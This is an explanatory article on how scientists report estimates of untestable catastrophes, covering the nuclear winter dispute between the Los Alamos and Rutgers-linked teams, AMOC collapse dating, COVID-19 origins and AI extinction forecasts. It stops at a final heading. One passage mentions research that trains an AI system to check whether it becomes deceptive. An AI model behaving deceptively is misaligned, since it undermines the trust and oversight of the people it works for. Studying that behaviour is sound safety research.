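# Scientific norms for reporting estimates of catastrophic quantities that can never be tested

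## What makes a catastrophic quantity untestable, and what can still be checked?

Some of the numbers that guide public policy describe disasters that nobody can stage, repeat or safely wait for. These include estimates of how far the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth, when a major system of Atlantic currents might collapse, whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or in a laboratory, and how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. Each of these quantities is untestable, meaning that no currently feasible experiment or safe observation can reveal its true value, although researchers may be able to test parts of the reasoning behind the estimate. The reason a quantity is untestable differs from case to case, and so does how much researchers can still check.

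### Four obstacles to a test

The cooling that a nuclear war would cause can't be measured directly without burning cities, which is unacceptable. The fires would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the surface. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, traces the effects from the choice of weapons and targets through to harvests and trade, and concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step. Scientists simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about how a war would unfold or how a modern city would burn.

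The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north from the tropics, raises a different difficulty because its collapse would be a single future event. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated the date from fluctuations in sea-surface temperature, and Morr (2026), in a critique of their method, gives their 95% interval as 2037 to 2109. If the AMOC were still running in 2110, we would know that the interval had missed, but too late to help anyone deciding about emissions now. A single result would also be too little to show whether the method is reliable.

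The origin of COVID-19 lies in the past, so a true answer already exists, but evidence is missing. WHO (2025) reported that China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan markets, or information about work and biosafety at the city's laboratories. WHO also had not seen other governments' intelligence reports on the origin, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Its advisory group still judged that the available evidence leans towards spillover from animals, while WHO's director-general kept every hypothesis open.

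An AI catastrophe that ended in human extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can check a theory of the world's end by experiment, "or at least, not more than once". The historical record is also biased, because anyone who looks back over it lives in a world that survived. Past frequencies therefore understate how often catastrophes that leave no observers happen, an effect Rowe and Beard call an anthropic shadow.

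Critics take this as a reason to stop giving such figures at all. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against putting a number on AI extinction, mainly argues that no outcome could show a stated 30% to be mistaken, because if humanity survives, the forecaster can point to the other 70%. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of such forecasts, and others can check them as a group. The extinction forecast doesn't belong to any comparable group. Rowe and Beard defend a more modest use of the numbers. An official deciding which of two risks should get money first needs only to rank them, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on an upper limit and act on that. This defence works only where the ranking or the limit has better support than the figure itself, which someone has to show in each case.

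### Weinberg's "trans-science"

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name trans-scientific to questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". They are questions of fact, and scientists can word them precisely.

His first example was low doses of radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that regulators accepted at the time, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting such a small rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and still 195 million at the 60% level.

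The second example, a catastrophic reactor accident, is closer to the subject here. Engineers estimate the chance of one by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the failure rates of the parts, which they often know from tests. Suppose the result is one accident per 10 million years of reactor operation. To check it, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and would expect only one accident in that time. Weinberg also objected that nobody can prove the tree includes every way a reactor might fail, and this objection applies to every estimate in this field.

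Weinberg argued that scientists have a particular duty to say which questions science can answer and which are "trans-scientific", meaning that it can't. For example, physics can settle whether a boiling-water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped. Whether all the rods could ever fail together is trans-scientific, and qualified experts disagree about it. Public hearings with cross-examination can push reluctant experts to make this distinction.

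Weinberg also applied the term to predicting what one person will do, such as Kennedy guessing Khrushchev's next move in the Cuban crisis, and to value judgments, such as which branch of science deserves funding. A letter in reply, printed in *Minerva* under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that his examples mixed questions that are inherently unanswerable with those that are unanswerable only for now. The origin of COVID-19 seems closer to the second kind, since evidence such as a laboratory notebook could still surface.

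Two decades later, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) went further in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, objecting that Weinberg's problems differed from ordinary applied science only in scale or technical feasibility. They were concerned with issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent", and wanted everybody with a stake in the outcome to help judge the quality of the evidence. Their description of Weinberg fits his mouse and reactor examples but is less fair to the rest of his essay, much of which concerns human behavior and values. Their remedy is also better suited to hazards that people can observe where they live. Local residents were the first to notice the pattern of symptoms that became known as Lyme disease, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a nuclear war would affect the stratosphere.

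### What researchers can still test

Weinberg's reactor tree suggests testing the parts of an estimate separately. The simplest parts are physical components. For instance, the National Academies committee recommended new field campaigns to measure emissions from urban and suburban fires, because the figures for black carbon (the dark, sunlight-absorbing part of soot) are highly uncertain.

Past events offer a second source of evidence. Nuclear winter modelers have often based the height of smoke on observations of mass fires, such as Hamburg's in the Second World War (*Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, 2020). But building materials and fire standards have changed since then, and the National Academies committee warned that old urban fires may be poor guides to new ones.

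Natural events sometimes resemble the experiment that scientists must not run. In August 2017, wildfires in western Canada pushed smoke into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air where particles can persist for years. Yu, Toon and colleagues compared satellite observations of the plume with a climate model in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*. The smoke climbed from 12 to 23 kilometers within two months because sunlight heated the black carbon and the warmed air rose. Models of nuclear winter rely on this self-lofting. Toon said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that scientists had predicted the rise in the 1980s and had now observed it for the first time. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) reports another case, in which a bubble of smoke reached 35 kilometers.

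The Canadian fire confirmed less than the match in plume height suggests, because Yu and colleagues chose the share of black carbon that made the model fit. The simulated plume stopped at 18 kilometers with 1% black carbon and reached 25 with 5%, and 2% gave the best agreement. Measurements in the plume of a 2013 wildfire were consistent with that choice, which gives it some independent support. The standard model overestimated how long the smoke would last in the stratosphere, at about 250 days when the real figure was about 150. The fire was also much smaller than the case it is used to test. Its whole plume held some 6,000 tonnes of black carbon, while studies of burning cities typically assume about 50,000 tonnes for each weapon and predict that the smoke will rise to 50 kilometers or more. The fire is therefore good evidence for the mechanism, but it can't be used to determine how much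 soot a city would produce.

Researchers can also test intermediate predictions, the option that critics of extinction forecasts prefer. For example, they can predict that a certain way of training an AI system will make it behave deceptively, then train it that way and check whether it does. The Cosmos Institute essay endorses such work but notes that no accepted model connects the results to a probability of extinction.

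Finally, anyone can check a calculation for internal errors. A person who gives a 60% chance to an animal origin of COVID-19 and 60% to a laboratory origin, while treating the two as exclusive, has made a mistake whatever the virus's true origin. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, a public archive of their data and programs, reported two coding errors in their own estimate of the AMOC's collapse date. Finding those errors required no new measurements of the ocean. However, such checks can't reveal a process that everyone forgot to include.

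### Terms for describing uncertainty

The wildfire smoke shows the difference between *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the values in a model whose form is assumed to be right, and *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about the form itself. Suppose that smoke decays steadily, falling to about 37% of its starting amount in one lifetime. With a lifetime of 250 days, 30% remains after 300 days. A modeler who is unsure of the lifetime by 20 days either way will report a range of 27% to 33%. With the observed lifetime of 150 days, only 14% remains, far outside that range. The standard model had left out the chemical reactions that, in the view of Yu and colleagues, destroyed much of the smoke. The interval of 2037 to 2109 for the AMOC has the same limitation, because it comes from fitting one simple model of a tipping point and covers only the doubt within that model. Funtowicz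 and Ravetz cite the statistician J. C. Bailar's view that, in large policy problems, other uncertainties are much larger than the random variation that statistical formulas capture.

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without a serious accident. If the true rate were 0.3% per reactor-year, a record this clean would occur only about 5% of the time, so a statistician can report a 95% *confidence interval* of 0 to 0.3%. The 95% means that the same procedure, applied repeatedly to different sets of reactors, would produce intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. A Bayesian *credible interval* does give that probability, based on prior assumptions as well as the data, but the two kinds of interval look alike in print.

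A *credible interval* does give that probability, but it requires a starting assumption. Someone who starts by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely also gets 0 to 0.3%. Someone whose prior confidence in the design is worth another 9,000 accident-free years gets 0 to 0.03%. The upper limits differ tenfold even though the record is the same, and such differences are common when the event has never happened.

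A *Bayes factor* measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. If a finding has a 60% probability under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second, the factor is 3. A reader who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the first hypothesis is true. A reader who started at 1 to 9 should move to 3 to 9, or 25%. Readers who agree about the evidence can therefore still reach different conclusions because they started from different odds. This is one of several reasons published odds on COVID-19's origin vary so widely.

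Starting odds often come from a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the odds of a new one. The Cosmos Institute essay cites John Graunt, who calculated from London's parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If the figure in one wealthy parish had been 20, a child born there would have belonged to two classes, London and the parish, with risks of 36% and 20%. Collecting more data would not settle which class to use. The choice is even harder for AI, because "new technology going wrong" and "species-level catastrophe" suggest very different frequencies.

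*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 17% to each of 200 events, about 34 of them should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster can achieve it by quoting the long-run average every time. Assessors therefore also use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower is better. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21, while claiming 90% worsens it to 0.25. If the gap were not squared, the same forecaster would do better by claiming 100%, with an expected score of 0.30 instead of 0.42. Every such rule needs an outcome to score, but no one will ever have a usable one for extinction.

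### Models and judgments

Estimates of untestable quantities come from models or from judgment. A *model-based estimate*, such as the AMOC interval, is a number calculated from explicit equations, simulations or statistical fits. A *judgment-based estimate*, such as a researcher's 15% probability of an AI catastrophe, is a number that people state from their overall assessment of the evidence.

Most real estimates mix the two. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman, in 2008, used the historical frequency of nuclear near misses to estimate the probability of another crisis like the one over Cuba. Getting from near misses to the probability of a catastrophe takes judgment, because no near miss on record has led to one. Funtowicz and Ravetz complained that the inputs to computer models of industrial risk may be experts' guesses. In its nuclear winter scenarios, the National Academies committee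 assumed that a country would fire half of its stockpile and hold the rest in reserve, while some earlier studies had assumed it would fire everything. This judgment about what governments would do in a war doubles or halves the number of warheads before anyone runs a climate model.

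## Why do two teams using the same climate model disagree about nuclear winter?

The standard test case for nuclear winter, the long global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, is a hypothetical war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of about the Hiroshima size over the other's cities. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated that such a war would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the same war at Los Alamos National Laboratory and found no nuclear winter in any run. Both teams used the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice together, but they disagree about the smoke that goes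 into it.

### From warheads to harvests

A nuclear winter estimate begins with a war scenario, which fixes the number of weapons, their size and where they explode. The flash of heat from each explosion then ignites flammable material. The blast that follows can start more fires, for example by breaking gas lines, or can blow flames out and leave smoldering rubble. How much burns depends on the buildings, vehicles and vegetation in the area and on how far the fires spread.

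When a fire lacks oxygen, some of the carbon in the fuel turns to soot instead of burning completely. Hot air carries the soot up, and how long it lasts depends largely on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere, above the rain, can last for years. As the surface cools, rainfall drops and growing seasons shorten.

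The last step is estimating harvests. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, cite crop models in which 5 million tonnes of soot cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. They also write that famine after a smaller nuclear war could threaten 1 to 2 billion people. That figure depends on human behavior as well as on the weather. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview for a United Nations panel, Jehn (2026) points out that the main famine study assumed that food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt little. Researchers who assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation concluded that the world could prevent many, and perhaps all, of the deaths.

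### The soot calculation

The middle steps reduce to a multiplication:

soot = number of bombs × area each one burns × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that escapes rain

Suppose that 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometers, the area that burned at Hiroshima, and that 2% of the fuel becomes soot, of which rain removes 20%. The 2% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the figure for a modern city after a nuclear attack. If the 1,300 square kilometers that burn hold 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter, the fires consume 52 million tonnes of fuel and produce about 1 million tonnes of soot, of which about 0.8 million tonnes escapes the rain. At 0.91 grams per square centimeter, about 0.2 million tonnes escapes. Reaching the 5 million tonnes that Mills and colleagues used would take about 24 grams per square centimeter.

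*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the fuel loads at issue in this dispute. A standard handbook on nuclear weapons gives 4 grams as the minimum for a firestorm, in which many separate fires merge into a single rising column. Critics calculated 0.91 grams for the area that Los Alamos simulated. The 24 grams is within the range of estimates for the wood in Hamburg's city blocks in the Second World War, 12 to 47 grams, and within the 12.6 to 94.5 grams that a 2007 study by Toon and colleagues gave for the 50 leading urban targets in India and Pakistan.

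Five million tonnes is therefore possible if the 2007 fuel estimates are right, but those estimates rest on limited data. Toon and colleagues worked from population density and surveys of developed countries, then halved the result because they had little information about South Asian cities. The other factors matter just as much. If 4% of the fuel became soot instead of 2%, 12 grams of fuel per square centimeter would be enough to produce 5 million tonnes. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which combination of assumptions produced it.

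### One climate model and two sources of smoke

Mills and colleagues used the 2007 study's estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot, which had already subtracted 20% for rain, rather than simulating fires themselves. They spread the soot through a layer between about 9 and 13.5 kilometers above India and Pakistan. Hess explains that they chose this height to match simulations of the smoke over wartime Hamburg and a 2001 wildfire in Alberta. At those latitudes the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometers, so the soot started below it. In the climate model, rain removed another 28% during the first months, and the remaining 3.6 million tonnes rose as sunlight warmed it. The Earth's surface cooled by an average of 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C in the fifth. Frosts shortened growing seasons by 10 to 40 days.

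Mills and colleagues simulated this war three times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread among the runs was small compared with the cooling. Every run began with the same mass of soot in the same layer of the atmosphere, so the spread measures the climate's natural variability and does not include uncertainty about the smoke.

Reisner and colleagues simulated the explosion and the fire as well. Their target was a generic suburb of Atlanta, for which they had data on buildings and vegetation. According to Hess, they were also reluctant to choose a foreign city because they worked at a weapons laboratory. The fires from 100 bombs produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of it below 12 kilometers. Most was below 9 kilometers, where rain removed 78% within two months.

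Los Alamos then ran its climate simulation again with the other team's soot, and got much the same result as the other team.

| Simulation | Soot at the start | Time for the soot to fall to 37% | Surface cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13.5 km | 8.7 years | Up to 1.6°C |
| Reisner and colleagues, with the other team's soot | 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 km | 8.4 years | Similar to earlier studies |
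| Reisner and colleagues, with their own soot | 3.7 million tonnes, mostly below 12 km | 4.2 years | Much smaller, and significant only in the first 5 years |

This swap is the most useful result in the dispute because it shows that the teams disagree about the *source term*, meaning the amount, type and height of the soot that the fires put into the atmosphere. Height matters most, since 3.7 million tonnes of soot, about three quarters of 5 million, produced far less than three quarters of the cooling. A difference of a few kilometers can determine whether sunlight lifts the soot before rain removes it. The swap doesn't test whether the climate model itself is right, because an error in the shared model would affect both teams' results.

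The two teams' soot amounts also represent different things. Reisner and colleagues counted all the burned fuel as soot, which made their 3.7 million tonnes an upper limit. *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) defends this choice as the basis for a claim about the maximum possible impact. Hess reports that Reisner and colleagues thought it overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. That would put the amount between about 0.04 and 0.4 million tonnes, a range that includes the 0.2 million in the worked example. Mills and colleagues, by contrast, presented 5 million tonnes as an amount that the war could actually produce. The amounts the two teams consider realistic therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

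### Did Los Alamos simulate the right fire?

In 2019, Toon, Charles Bardeen and Alan Robock, a Rutgers University climate scientist who worked on the 2014 study, published a critique of the Los Alamos paper. Hess summarizes their objections. They calculated that the suburb held 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimeter across the whole simulated area, but only 0.14 in the 13 square kilometers around the target. Every one of the 100 Indian and Pakistani urban areas in their own studies held more than ten times as much. Reisner and colleagues had also assumed dry, stable air and followed the fire for only 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. Robock and his co-authors argued that Reisner's team had not tested the worst case, because their model had not produced a firestorm.

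The Los Alamos team answered the point about fuel with two new simulations. Raising the load from about 1 gram to 4 grams per square centimeter roughly doubled the soot. Raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, rather than the 72-fold that the simple multiplication above would give, because the fire used up oxygen faster than fresh air could flow in. This is a case of structural uncertainty, which a modeler would never discover by only trying different fuel loads in that formula. If the sixfold increase applied to the whole war, the upper limit would rise to about 22 million tonnes. Correcting for the overstated soot would bring it down to between 0.2 and 2 million tonnes, well short of 5 million.

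Reisner and colleagues' answer about time is weaker. They argued that paper and other thin fuels burn first and create the strong updraft, while furniture and other thick fuels smolder later and send less soot high into the air. That may be true, but they did not simulate the later hours, and a city with 72 grams of fuel per square centimeter has far more left to burn after 40 minutes than a suburb does.

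Reisner's team agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They maintained that one was unlikely in South Asian cities anyway, because the blast would knock down the many concrete buildings and the rubble would smother the fires. Robock's co-authors and the 2014 team instead based their assumptions about fire on Hiroshima, a city built largely of wood. Hess calls for laboratory tests of whether modern building materials burn, and for surveys of what real buildings contain. Reisner told a seminar in November 2019 that recent simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles and Chicago had also failed to produce a firestorm. These results are hard to interpret without a simulation of Hiroshima or Hamburg to show whether the model can produce a firestorm where one really happened.

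Reisner and colleagues conceded that the role of moisture needed more research. When damp, smoky air rises and cools, its water vapor condenses and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps studied this latent heat in 2022, and Jehn says it enables soot to reach the stratosphere. If so, the Los Alamos simulation omitted an essential process by using dry air. But condensation also makes rain, and Reisner and colleagues suspect that rain would remove more of the soot than the 20% that the 2007 study assumed. The National Academies committee lists the removal of soot by rain as a major unknown, so adding moisture to the fire model could raise or lower the estimate of how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

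Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, published a study in 2020. Jehn describes its main lesson as being that the climate effects depend on how much soot is produced and on assumptions about how much material can burn. Robock, Xia and Mian list it among the studies that found similar climate effects from similar amounts of smoke. Both descriptions can be correct, because studies can agree on the effects of a given amount of smoke and still differ on how much smoke there would be.

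Averaging the teams' results would be a mistake. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that firestorms either form or don't, so a forecaster should estimate how likely they are and weight the soot accordingly. If a city with a firestorm sent up 50,000 tonnes of soot and a city without one sent up 2,000, the average of 26,000 tonnes might not match any city. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, bombed the same week, did not. Hess thinks the uneven ground at Nagasaki was the likely reason.

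Both teams stated their conclusions more firmly than this evidence allows. Mills and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the war "could produce" the 5 million tonnes, but that the cooling, frosts and ozone loss "would" happen. Reisner and colleagues called significant global cooling "highly unlikely" in 2018, but a year later they wrote that researchers had to fill critical gaps before anyone could meaningfully assess the probability of nuclear winter.

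### Who can check the work?

Other researchers could resolve some of this disagreement if they could run the Los Alamos fire model. According to Jehn, the laboratory's data and code are not easily available, so independent scientists can't reproduce its calculations. Robock and his co-authors made the same complaint in 2019. Outsiders can't test, for instance, whether the soot levels off at high fuel loads because of real physics or because of how the model supplies air to the fire.

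In *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (2026), Harrison and colleagues released results from the Rutgers simulations for others to use. This makes the work easier to check, but it has also led many scientists to build on the same few simulations. Jehn warns that the field is small and relies heavily on the same underlying data. Ten papers on crops, fisheries and sea ice that start from the same soot assumptions provide no more evidence for those assumptions than one paper does.

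Critics, including Reisner and colleagues, say the Rutgers group's assumptions are too pessimistic. The National Academies committee gave this criticism some support when it found that most research on the oceans had considered only wars that escalate greatly and strike cities dense with fuel. But not all of the assumptions are pessimistic. Mills and colleagues left out the coating of other materials that soot particles are likely to pick up, which might increase the sunlight the soot absorbs by about 50%. A technical change to their model also made the simulated Earth cloudier than the real one, which may have led them to underestimate the cooling.

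Each side also has an interest in the answer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, partly funded the Los Alamos study. Mills and colleagues end their abstract by saying that their results should motivate the elimination of nuclear weapons. These interests are a good reason to want calculations that a third party can repeat, though they don't show that either team made an error.

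### What the National Academies did and declined to do

The National Academies committee first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the source term. The two teams differ on this step, so the public can't fully follow the review of their disagreement. In a second, unclassified phase, the committee examined the research on every step from the explosions to the effects on society. Its remit did not include radioactive fallout.

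The committee drew up four scenarios for future modelers: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a more limited one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It ran no models itself and did not say how any of the four would affect the climate. It concluded that the combined uncertainties of all the steps prevent anyone from predicting precise outcomes for a particular war.

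That is a fair reason not to publish a single temperature for each war. It is a less convincing reason to publish none, because the committee could have collected existing results on how much cooling follows from a given mass of soot at a given height, without saying how likely each mass was. Robock, Xia and Mian read the review as support for their side. They think the question is no longer whether nuclear war could have severe environmental effects but how to model them better. Yet they also identify the behavior of fires in cities and industrial areas as a key unknown, which Los Alamos researchers have emphasized since 2018.

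The committee mainly recommends a series of *model intercomparisons*, in which several teams run their own models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have long used these to find out why their models differ. The committee proposes a separate exercise for each step of the nuclear winter calculation. For example, fire modelers would estimate lower and upper limits for the amount of soot, and climate modelers would then all run the same set of values between those limits. This would show how much of the disagreement arises at each step. The committee also wants modelers to try a range of smoke heights, amounts and compositions instead of relying on simple assumptions about height.

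The committee makes very many recommendations and does not rank them by priority. Lack of money is another obstacle. Robock, Xia and Mian report that the key US federal agencies do not fund studies of this kind.

### New climate models with the smoke already chosen

Several teams have recently simulated nuclear wars with other climate models. Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The simulation started with 5 million tonnes of soot released into the stratosphere, according to the preprint's abstract. The study therefore provides a new check on the climate response to soot, but not on how much soot a war would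 produce.

The supplement to the preprint does explain why 5 million tonnes is plausible. About 30 million people live in the region, and the team assumed roughly 11 tonnes of fuel per person, again using the 2007 study. They counted only the 70% of people who live in towns, turned 4% of the fuel into soot and subtracted 20% for rain. They also assumed that 30% to 70% of the urban fuel lay where the bombs would start fires, which gave a range of 1.4 to 7.1 million tonnes of soot.

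That last assumption affects the result most. The same supplement's estimate of local fallout assumes 100 bombs spaced evenly across the region, which covers about 613,000 square kilometers and averages 49 people per square kilometer. If each bomb burned 13 square kilometers, the fires would consume the fuel associated with only about 64,000 people and produce roughly 0.02 million tonnes of soot. Producing 5 million tonnes requires targeting cities, so the choice of targets changes the result more than 200-fold.

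In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of soot and of other organic particles in the smoke. That is a step towards what the National Academies committee asked for, but they still chose the smoke's height in advance, using the same band of air pressure as Mills and colleagues.

In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) ran the Canadian Earth System Model with soot amounts from 12 to 24 million tonnes, again at that height. Their results suggest the climate step may be less settled than the Los Alamos swap implies. More than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometers and disappeared within a year, whereas the simulation by Mills and colleagues lost only 28% early on. The soot that rose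 higher took about three and a half years to fall to 37% of its peak, compared with 8.7 years in the 2014 study. With 12 million tonnes, the world's surface warmed by about 0.4°C in the first northern summer before the longer cooling began.

In an open referee report on this preprint, Robock requested major revisions and asked why the soot vanished so quickly. Part of the reason might be that the Canadian model represents the stratosphere coarsely. Robock also objected that the team had called for comparisons between models but chosen soot amounts different from the 5, 15, 27 and 37 million tonnes used in earlier work, which prevented direct comparison. An anonymous referee doubted that three runs for most soot amounts were enough to establish how the temperature response changes with the amount of soot. Cheung and colleagues posted replies in April 2026. If the rapid loss of soot holds up,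 two climate models given smoke at the same height can produce substantially different estimates of how much of it lasts.

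## Can the date or chance of an Atlantic circulation collapse be estimated?

Researchers who try to date a collapse of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) start from similar sea-temperature records but disagree about which equation to fit to them. One equation puts the tipping point at about 2065, but another equation with no tipping point fits the same record at least as well.

### How an ocean current can tip

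The AMOC carries warm, salty water north. The water cools on the way, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The current brings much of the salt that makes the northern water dense. If rain or meltwater from Greenland dilutes that water, less of it sinks, so the current slows and brings less salt, which slows it further. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that such a circulation could switch between "on" and "off", though according to *Atlantic overturning* it is unclear whether the real one can. A collapse would sharply cool northern Europe and shift rainfall elsewhere.

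A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra change moves a system into a different stable state. In many climate models, the AMOC weakens in step with warming and could collapse without crossing such a threshold. Researchers generally call this a collapse once the flow has dropped by about 80%.

Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from a disturbance such as an unusually stormy winter. Scientists call this critical slowing down and look for two signs. Each month's reading resembles the previous month's more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the readings swing more widely (higher variance), because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In the equation that Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen fitted to the Atlantic, a disturbance before 1924 shrank to 37% of its size in about four months. If that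 time doubled, the variance would double and the correlation between consecutive months would rise from 0.78 to 0.88.

Measuring these signs takes a long record, and instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that scientists need 29 to 67 years of such data just to detect a decline. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, simulated a collapse in a full climate model. The signs appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

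### One equation and one date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used a substitute that goes back to 1870. They took the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland, which should cool relative to the rest of the ocean when the AMOC brings it less heat. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the global average warming of the sea surface, which left one number for each month. They assumed that this number, X, obeys the following equation:

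dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

The last term stands for random disturbances of size σ. The pressure on the system is λ, which starts out negative. While it is negative, X has a stable resting level above m and an unstable level the same distance below. As λ rises, the two levels move towards each other. When λ reaches zero, they meet and disappear, and nothing stops X from falling. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ was constant until 1924 and has risen in a straight line since. Under that assumption, λ must eventually reach zero, so the data can change the estimated date of the tipping point but not whether the model predicts one.

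They then looked for the values under which the recorded temperatures would be most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the best fit, λ reaches zero 141 years after 1924, in 2065. A simpler method, which extrapolates the variance and autocorrelation measured in a sliding 55-year window, gave 2057. To get the interval, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and re-estimated the date from each. The middle 95% of the dates ran from 2037 to 2109.

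The interval above is the corrected one. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in April 2023, their reply to the journal's referees gave 2021 to 2079, and the published paper gave 2025 to 2095 in July. One of the two coding errors mentioned earlier, which mixed up consecutive months' observations in one step of the calculation, had shifted the estimate by eight years. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen posted the corrected program in September 2024, and the *Author Correction* followed in August 2025. Long before that, Scimex had told reporters in *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* that the collapse could come "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095", which presented the ends of a 95% interval as hard limits.

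The Ditlevsens chose this equation because it describes any system of this general type once the system is close enough to its tipping point. They also showed that the same curve fits simulations in which modelers slowly added fresh water to the Atlantic, even some way from the threshold. They conceded that the collapse might be only partial and that the uncertainty would be larger if their model was wrong. Even so, they predicted tipping as soon as mid-century "with high confidence".

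### A different equation and no date

Niklas Boers of the Technical University of Munich rejected the estimate on the day the paper appeared. He agreed that the AMOC had lost stability over the past century, but told Science Media Centre Spain (2023) that the uncertainties were too high to estimate a date. He also co-wrote *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024), which tested the method on artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The system had a downward trend and random disturbances that lasted longer as time went on. The maximum likelihood method still gave a tipping date every time.

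One could reply that the artificial system was nothing like the Atlantic. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, dealt with this by fitting a slightly more general equation to the Ditlevsens' own record. They replaced the squared term with a cubic one:

dX = −(A(X − m)³ + C(X − m) + λ) dt + σ dB

This equation can have a tipping point if C is negative, but if C is positive, the pull back towards the resting level never disappears and X declines smoothly however far λ rises. The best fit gave a C of 1.68, so the projected AMOC keeps weakening without tipping. The cubic equation scored better, by 10 and 5 points, on two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalize extra terms.

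Morr and colleagues next generated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted cubic equation. About 75% passed the Ditlevsens' test for significant warning signs, although none was heading for a tipping point. The original method still placed the tipping around the middle of this century. With the cubic equation, recovery slows for a while and then speeds up again, and no one can tell from a record that ends in 2020 whether the ocean will follow this course or tip. The cubic projection is also an extrapolation from the same 150 years, so its better fit doesn't establish that the AMOC is safe. But it does show that the tipping point in the Ditlevsens' result came from their equation.

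Both forecasts also depend on the pressure rising at a constant rate. The Ditlevsens argued that the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which determines the gas's warming effect, has risen at a nearly constant rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that it would continue to do so only in the most extreme emissions scenario, with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuel use.

### Does a 95% interval contain the truth 95% of the time?

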